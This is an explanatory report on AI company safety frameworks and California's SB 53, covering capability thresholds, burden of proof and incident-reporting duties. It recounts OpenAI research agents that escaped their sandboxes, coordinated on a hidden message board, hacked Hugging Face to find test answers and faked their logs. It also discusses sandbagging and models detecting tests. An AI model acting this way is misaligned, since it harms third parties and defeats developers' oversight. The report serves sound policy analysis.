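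CB-2 got its present wording in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that the earlier text covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Mowshowitz objects that the new text considers only whether a model replaces scarce expertise and ignores other ways it could help. This leaves a gap. If a state weapons program already employs a world-leading specialist and the model makes that specialist three times faster, the model has replaced nobody, so on the most natural reading it has not crossed CB-2.

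In mid-2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had biological thresholds close to Karnofsky's, as he noted in his primer, but the same capability could trigger different duties at each company. OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical. It could deploy a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or below, and could keep developing it only if that grade was high or below. Whether a model able to teach weapon-making crossed the line therefore depended partly on how good OpenAI judged its filters to be. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards without saying which safeguards went with which level. If a model reached a level too early, the company would pause work "or implement additional protocols".

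### When nobody can tell

Most thresholds specify an ability, but many don't say how sure the company has to be that a model has it. As a hypothetical example, suppose evaluators estimate a 40 percent chance that a new model could help a novice build a weapon. A rule that requires safeguards only once someone has shown the ability with 90 percent confidence would not apply to this model, while a rule that requires them until someone has brought the estimate below 5 percent would. The same evidence and threshold can therefore lead to different duties, depending on the burden of proof.

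This matters because tests don't give clear answers. If they did, nearly every model would come out close to 0 or 100 percent. In its February post on the rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but those results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

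Anthropic has changed where its policy places the burden of proof. From October 2024, the policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so an inconclusive test counted against the model. Version 3.4 treats the threshold for automated AI research as met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, so the burden is now to show that the model has reached the threshold. It specifies no standard of proof for the biological thresholds.

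A requirement that applies unless the company rules out the danger is safer, but it needs to state how much doubt is acceptable. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, because someone may later find a better way to prompt or fine-tune the model. Without a stated limit, the requirement would cover every model, and companies would start to ignore it.

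### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's adoption of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections is the clearest case of a threshold changing what a company did, although the finding behind it was never definite. The protections were aimed at people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the main model, and stronger defenses against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

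Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, so it took what it calls a precautionary approach.

The best evidence that the policy affected Anthropic's behavior is the company's preparation. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. That October it published a plan for the classifiers, seven months before it activated them. It later credited the policy with getting a fast-growing staff to see safeguards as a requirement for launch. A company with no such rule could easily have released the model first and added filters when they were ready.

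On the other hand, Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices. Fear of a disaster, or of being blamed for one, might have been enough to make Anthropic add safeguards too. But the comparison is imperfect because several of the other companies had written frameworks modeled on Anthropic's. A reasonable guess is that Anthropic would have built bioweapons filters anyway, and that the threshold led it to have them ready when the model was released instead of some months later. That guess relies largely on the company's own account of its motives.

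Anthropic also loosened the standard in May 2025, shortly before it took effect that month. On May 14, the company exempted ASL-3 security from having to stop theft by sophisticated insiders and by all insiders working for a foreign state. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Its reasoning, which may well be correct, was that the weapons scenario involved large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model would add little to the risk.

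Anthropic also says it implemented the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs", but warns that this may not hold at higher levels. It cites a RAND report that describes the strongest grade of security for model weights as "currently not possible". The May 2025 case is good evidence that a threshold can bring forward a safeguard that a company has nearly finished, but much weaker evidence that a company would comply with a threshold that required it to stop selling its best model for a year.

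### Reasons to distrust a finding of "not crossed"

Evaluators call a test saturated when so many models pass it that it can no longer separate dangerous models from merely knowledgeable ones. Saturation can make even a numerical threshold ineffective. In September 2026 Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out an online influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the evaluation appeared saturated and the people being manipulated were simulated. Both reasons are sensible, but if a developer can set aside a score after seeing it, the threshold depends on the developer's judgment.

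Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more commonly tell test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no instances of it. The card also ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned AI that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Any threshold that depends on a low score has this weakness, because a model that hides an ability gets the same result as one that lacks it.

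The other difficulty lies with the company. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs it an amount C, in delay, security spending and lost sales. Suppose also that a false denial would cost it L if somebody exposed it, and that the chance of exposure is q. A company that cared only about its own interests would declare the threshold crossed only when

qL > C.

C is small when the commitment requires filters that annoy a few customers, but enormous when it requires a pause of several months. Ambiguous tests also keep q low, since outsiders can't easily prove that a judgment call was wrong. As with the treaties that Downs and colleagues modeled, the pressure to break the commitment is greatest when it requires the most.

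Anthropic has said something close to this about itself. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, published an explanation of the reasoning. In Williams and Freund's summary, crossing one of the old policy's higher thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare one crossed, and the public could have been misled about the risk. The rewrite dealt with this mainly by lowering C. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause and committed to publishing regular risk reports that acknowledge when a model poses significant risks.

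Whether this change was an improvement depends on what one wants from a threshold. An honest report that a model is dangerous is more useful than a false finding that it is safe, and the company now has less incentive to deny that a model has crossed a threshold. But it has less incentive because crossing a threshold now obliges it to do less. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to see it as better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

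### Margins, outside reviewers and fixed tests

A framework can keep the same consequences for crossing a threshold and try to make the finding that a model has crossed it more reliable. One way is to add a safety margin, so that the duty applies when tests suggest a model is getting close. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in scaling between the tested model and the danger level. The company later admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. In October 2024 it replaced the figure with informal estimates, arguing that the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. A margin only helps if someone can measure how far a model is from the threshold, which is impossible with a saturated test.

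*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, each tied to how far a model reduces a particular bottleneck in making a weapon. This seems more workable than a single multiple because testers can examine one bottleneck at a time, though the company would still have to choose the bottlenecks.

Outside review addresses the conflict of interest more directly. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR had access to some non-public material, and its readiness to disagree in public is a good sign. However, its disagreement triggered no duty. Reviewers comment, but the company's two officers still decide.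 Version 3.4 requires a full external review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report is also heavily redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A finding that a model has not crossed the biology threshold therefore gets no mandatory outside review unless the trust requests it.

Under a fixed protocol, a company would say in advance which tests it will run and which results count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic's first policy specified its evaluations, but the company dropped this in 2024. It reasoned that predefined tests can miss new risks or set off a duty too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are fair objections to fixing a test for years, but they are weaker when the test is fixed for only one model. Before testing a new model, a company could publish the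 scores that would count as crossing the threshold, or deposit them with an outsider, and then replace the tests for the next model. It could still argue that a bad result was misleading, but it would have to do so openly.

### The thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic's recent models show that CB-2 now matters a great deal in some respects and little in others. The company releases each of its most powerful models in two forms. Claude Fable is for the general public, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for approved organizations.

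In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Two weeks before the release, Anthropic had replaced CB-2's wording about assisting moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. The finding is much like the old wording, but "well-resourced" and "moderately resourced" may not mean the same thing, so it is uncertain whether the model would have crossed the old threshold. Still, the case shows that clarifying a threshold can affect whether a model crosses it.

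Although the company considered the threshold not crossed, it launched the public version with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the model's safeguards, which also cover other subjects, sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in under 5 percent of sessions on average. A biologist would presumably have triggered them far more often.

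In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence, found that Anthropic had based most of this conclusion on exercises with human participants, in which the model failed to supply strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. As far as the group knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May.

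Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9, and Anthropic again found that CB-2 had not been crossed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. Participants worked on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports.

- No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
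- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- The model still made "subtle yet pervasive" errors of judgment, such as overestimating how new a small variation on existing work was.

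The feasibility scores and the errors support Anthropic's finding, since a world-leading specialist would presumably do better. The time saved is evidence against it, because it grew by almost 80 percent from one model to the next. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic never said what higher number would have changed its answer. A reader can't tell whether 5 out of 10 for feasibility, or 30 working days saved, would have been enough. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release.

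Under version 3.4, a finding that the model crossed CB-2 would have committed Anthropic to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. The near-total block on biology at Fable 5's launch had already met much of the first commitment for the public model. The more demanding measure at that level, security strong enough to keep state-backed thieves from the model's weights, appears only among the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

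## Incidents that set off a duty to report

A company applying a capability threshold has to judge what a model could do. A duty to report incidents depends on something that has already happened, which is usually easier to establish, but the drafters still have to decide how serious an event must be to require a report. California requires reports only for very serious events. When OpenAI's models attacked another company in the summer of 2026, state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

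### California's definition

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists four kinds:

- Stolen or altered weights: "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury".
- Catastrophe: "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
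- Loss of control: "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- Deception: a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This counts only outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. On a plain reading, if a gang used a model to shut down a power grid and directed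 every step itself, the developer would not have to report it, whatever the damage. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline also applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If thieves copied the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, many people might be in danger, but neither deadline would apply until somebody was hurt, because the theft wouldn't count as a critical safety incident before then.

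The injury condition came from amendments made shortly before the bill reached its final form, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. In a transcript from the news organization CalMatters, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, presented an earlier version to a committee and gave "a loss of model control" as an example of what companies would report, without mentioning that somebody would have to be injured first.

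### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face back to May, when OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. OpenAI ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, inside isolated computers called sandboxes. Many of these agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

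On May 12, one agent left a note for the others on a shared internal system, and this grew into a message board. On May 26, an agent reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the managers who later handled the security response did not know about the board or understand its importance. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out the shared system. Engineers rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the board, and restarted the evaluations. By July 8, the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

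The agents were taking a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym, with some of their usual safeguards turned down. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board. Stuck agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On July 9, they got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They then broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

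One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found those answers.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on July 20 and disclosed this the next day. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and nobody has reported an injury.

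### Fitting the facts to the definition

SB 53 would apply only if a model above its computing threshold was involved. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models, but gives no computing figure. If the model was large enough, the attack would also have to fit one of the law's four kinds of incident.

The incident was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't meet the legal definition because nobody was hurt. The same conduct would have been reportable if the agents had damaged a hospital's records while looking for answers and a patient had been hurt as a result. The provision on stolen weights also requires injury, so it wouldn't apply here even if the agents had taken weights.

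The provision on catastrophes fits the agents' conduct well, since they carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control. But nobody has suggested the damage came near $1 billion.

The remaining trigger, deception, is a closer call. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like a deceptive way to subvert monitoring. It is harder to tell whether the exclusion for evaluations applies. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to bring out "this behavior", though Mission Local describes it as covering all evaluations. KQED notes that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. The exclusion doesn't apply if "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, because ExploitGym was not designed to elicit that. But if it means getting around security controls in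 general, OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit it.

The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator could cite OpenAI's own description of the attack as a "warning shot" and as evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI could reply that stealing the answers to a test is very different from killing 50 people. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found that the attack might meet one or more elements of the deception provision but thought it far less clear that it met them all.

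The injury condition and the $1 billion floor therefore exclude the attack from three of the four provisions, and whether the fourth covers it depends on disputed wording. The company is the first to interpret that wording, and it has an obvious reason to prefer a reading that doesn't require it to report.

### The hearing on August 10

Two committees of the California Assembly questioned companies and officials about the attack on August 10. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asks whether the state's new reporting portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave no number, but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He had already told the committees that what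 the state knew about the recent incidents came from voluntary disclosure.

Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In context, she seems to have meant that it was unclear which companies were large enough for the law to cover. She separately criticized the definition of an incident, which she said left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn. A loss of control counts as an incident if it injures one person, but she read the law as requiring a threat to 50 people or $1 billion in damage, figures that define a catastrophe. The Assembly's background paper mentions death, injury and $1 billion in damage but not deception. Snow's answer didn't address deception either, although it was the only provision the attack might have met.

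The Office of Emergency Services later defended the law to Mission Local, arguing that legislators never meant companies to report "every cybersecurity incident". That is reasonable as a general principle, since the office has no use for reports of phishing emails and lost laptops. But it is a weak defense here, because Snow himself had told the committees that these incidents differed from ordinary cyber threats in that there was "no attacker" and no human had directed the intrusions.

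The incidents he had in mind included some at other companies. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic's representative, Kyla Guru, told the committees that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages reports about such models but doesn't require them.

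Bauer-Kahan suggested that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than what the state would get under SB 53. She was right about the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI published a long technical account. But Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to a May attack in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, nobody had disclosed that attack before, and SB 53 didn't cover it.

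### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Wiener had written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Wiener, then running for Congress, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) largely supports him. The bill would have required a developer to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. It defined this as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways. One was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which describes the agents' attack well. Another was a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", which describes the sandboxes' failure to contain them. The definition did not require anyone to be injured and made no exception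 for evaluations.

The doubt concerns the words "demonstrably increases". A critical harm meant, for example, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed its agents' capabilities but did not make such a disaster more likely. That argument is weak for the days when hundreds of agents had access to another company's servers and nobody at OpenAI knew. It is stronger for the warning signs in May and June, when the agents had reached the internet but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. Wiener is probably right about the attack, but it is less certain that the bill would have forced OpenAI to report those earlier signs.

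SB 1047's reporting period would also have started sooner. SB 53's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident, while SB 1047's 72 hours could also have run from when the developer learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. A company therefore could not have waited to finish investigating before reporting.

### OpenAI's request

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Its proposed scope covered "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the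 hack*).

This wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring an injury. But because it protects third parties, it might not cover an agent that escaped its sandbox and took over part of OpenAI's own network until the agent threatened somebody else. The message board and the June 27 alert could therefore fall outside the rule, even though they were the best opportunities to prevent the attack.

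The monitoring requirement would be expensive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An expert interviewed for the article thought OpenAI's request for regulation might also protect its lead by hindering competitors. That is a fair suspicion about OpenAI's motives but a weaker objection to the rule, because a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations can probably afford to monitor what the model does.

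No amendment appears to have followed the request, which came ten days before the end of California's two-year legislative session. In late October, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) described legislators still questioning AI executives and calling for new rules. On November 10, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

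Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the law provides no special way to update its definition of a critical safety incident. The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations about which models and developers the law covers, but not about that definition.

### The European deadlines

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets a different reporting deadline for each kind of harm. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

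| Event | EU Code: first report due | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No separate category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Only with an injury or a catastrophe |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophe |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Bodily injury as for death; property damage only above $1 billion |
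| A model deceives its developer | No separate category | 15 days, under the conditions above |

The Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself. OpenAI found on July 20 that its models were connected to the attack, so a first report to the EU's AI Office would have been due by July 25. If SB 53 had applied, a report to California would not have been due until August 4.

The European rules also have gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two other incidents involving OpenAI, the RubyGems incident in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it reported the second to the AI Office. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. One likely source of that uncertainty is the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which lists harm to people,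 infrastructure, rights, property and the environment but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company could therefore argue that the Code's category goes further than the Act.

### Waiting for harm or reporting near misses

Under SB 53, companies mainly have to report incidents that have already caused harm. Injuries are rare and leave records, so companies can tell fairly easily when they have to report, and officials get few reports that don't matter. But when a model has injured somebody, the victim, the police or the press will often know already, whereas outsiders can find out about a message board inside OpenAI's network only if the company tells them. The state would therefore learn more from reports of incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover than from the reports the law requires.

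A near-miss rule needs a short deadline as well as a broad definition. If the June 27 alert had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report to the state by June 30, nine days before the agents first entered another company's system. With a 15-day deadline, the report would not have been due until July 12, in the middle of the attack.

A report on June 30 probably would not have stopped anything, though. OpenAI's staff looked at the alert and saw no reason to halt the evaluation, and an official reading a short summary would have known less than they did. The report might have mattered more if a state official had been able to call OpenAI and ask what the agents were doing on the internet, or if several companies had reported similar events and an official had noticed the pattern.

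OpenAI found that during one training run its models increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. If every such attempt were reportable, a single company might file thousands of reports. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" each incident report a developer sends, so its staff would have to read them all and could easily miss an important one.

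A broad definition can also discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and its reporting section doesn't require anyone to search for one. Anthropic chose to check its 141,000 logs. If each case it found had required a report and perhaps led to an investigation, its lawyers might have advised against the search. This is the best argument for the monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed, since a company that has to look can't avoid reporting by not looking. Keeping reports confidential also makes companies less reluctant to search. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish only anonymized yearly summaries.

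A rule could also exclude failed attempts, which would lead to far fewer reports. For example, it could require a report within 72 hours whenever a model gains access to a computer or network that its developer had meant to keep it out of. This rule would have covered the agent that reached the internet on May 26, and the team that noticed such access in late May would have had to report it more than a month before the attack. But the developer decides what is off limits, so a company that gave its agents open internet access from the start would have less to report. The rule would therefore also have to require some limits, such as running hacking tests on networks with no outside connection.

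## What must be done once the duty applies

When a model crosses a threshold or an incident meets a legal definition, the company has to act. Depending on how the rule is written, it could have to write a paragraph about its own practices or halt work on its best model.

The examples below run from the least restrictive action to the most. Several come from OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, and one comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The xAI example comes from Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the findings of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog.

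| Action | Example | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | SB 53: explain in a framework how the company approaches internal governance | How good the governance is |
| Publish | Frontier Governance Framework: publish a log of changes within 30 days of a material update | What the changes are |
| Assess | Preparedness Framework: run a set of automated tests on every covered model before deployment | Which tests to use and how to respond |
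| Apply a named safeguard | Preparedness Framework: make staff log in with multi-factor authentication | What else to add |
| Reach a stated result | xAI's framework: deploy a model only if it lies no more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | How to get there |
| Stop | Preparedness Framework: halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | Whether the model has reached the level |

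A duty to describe or publish lets a company carry on as before, though it may improve a practice it would be embarrassed to describe. A duty to adopt a named safeguard is easy to check, but the safeguard may not work. A company can install multi-factor authentication and still lose its model's weights to a dishonest employee. A duty to achieve a stated result is closer to what the public cares about, but it depends on a good measurement, and a company can train a model to do well on one particular test.

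How precisely a rule defines an action doesn't determine how much the action restricts a company. The 30-day deadline for a log of changes is precise but restricts very little. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a highly capable model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm would restrict the company a great deal if anyone could establish what the promise required. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, calls this standard "super vague" because sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds like the right goal at any level of capability.

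### Words that decide what counts as a breach

OpenAI promises that every covered model "undergoes" its automated tests before deployment, so releasing one without them would prove a breach. Its promise about outside testers is much harder to break. OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it deems that a model warrants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible". A critic would have to show that OpenAI had privately concluded that the model needed deeper testing, that a tester was available and that the work was feasible. Although OpenAI wrote "will", it decides whether each condition is met. In the later framework, OpenAI wrote only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which it cannot breach because "may" does not require it to consult anyone.

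"Aim to" and similar phrases turn a promise about results into a promise about effort. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, "will strive" to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. The group keeps this promise even if it tries and fails. "As appropriate" leaves the amount of action to the company. OpenAI tailors its safety measures "as appropriate" to bring risks down to "acceptable levels", so a critic who thinks it did too little has to dispute the meanings OpenAI has already chosen for both phrases.

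"Adequate" and "sufficient" can bind more tightly because somebody else could judge whether the standard is met, as courts routinely do when they decide whether a driver took reasonable care. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, however, the Safety Advisory Group only recommends whether safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. That decision stands unless the board reverses it or a court or regulator intervenes.

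A dispute over a Google model depended on the meaning of "material". Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, according to Gallagher, Google released an updated reasoning mode called Deep Think that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it ran on, had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the existing ones applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. A score that more than doubles is hard to see as anything but a material increase. But Google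 could argue that puzzle-solving is weak evidence of dangerous abilities, and its framework did not assign the decision to anyone else.

### Deadlines and defaults

If a duty has no deadline, a company that has done nothing can always say that it has not complied yet. If Google's framework had required it to publish the results of new evaluations before users got access to an updated model, The Midas Project could have checked on February 12 whether Google had complied, without first establishing which model was running.

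OpenAI's newer framework sets deadlines, but mostly for reviewing documents. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every 12 months. Every six months, it will "determine whether to update" the safety report on its most capable models, so it can meet the deadline by deciding not to update it.

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the company misses it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks. xAI finished its framework six months late, according to Gallagher, and Stelling and colleagues list six signers that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. These companies faced no consequences under the commitments, because no restriction took effect when the deadline passed.

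OpenAI's rule for Critical capabilities, the higher of its two levels, does have a default. When OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need. It committed to "halt further development" of any model that reached the level before it had done so, so a delay in specifying the safeguards hurts the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, recounts that by September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and designated it Critical. The default gave OpenAI a reason to revise the framework, though the attack on Hugging Face was probably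 reason enough.

The default is weaker than it looks, though, because the halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which it can do by writing a document. A separate passage requires the safeguards to be in place during development, but the test is again whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. High is the level below Critical and covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three hacking benchmarks. On one, a set of simulated networks, it completed 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached High but could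 not rule it out.

OpenAI therefore activated safeguards against misuse by customers, such as automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often ask for risky help. The dispute was about OpenAI's own use of the model. A model with strong hacking skills might be able to defeat its developer's controls if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developer did not intend.

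The *Preparedness Framework* has a table that lists each capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI will apply. For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards entry is "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", with a reference to an appendix that explains the standard.

OpenAI explains the purpose of the safeguards in the risk column, where it warns that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

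Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well as a promise. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had already written in the system card that it "recently realized" its wording "is ambiguous". It had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy.

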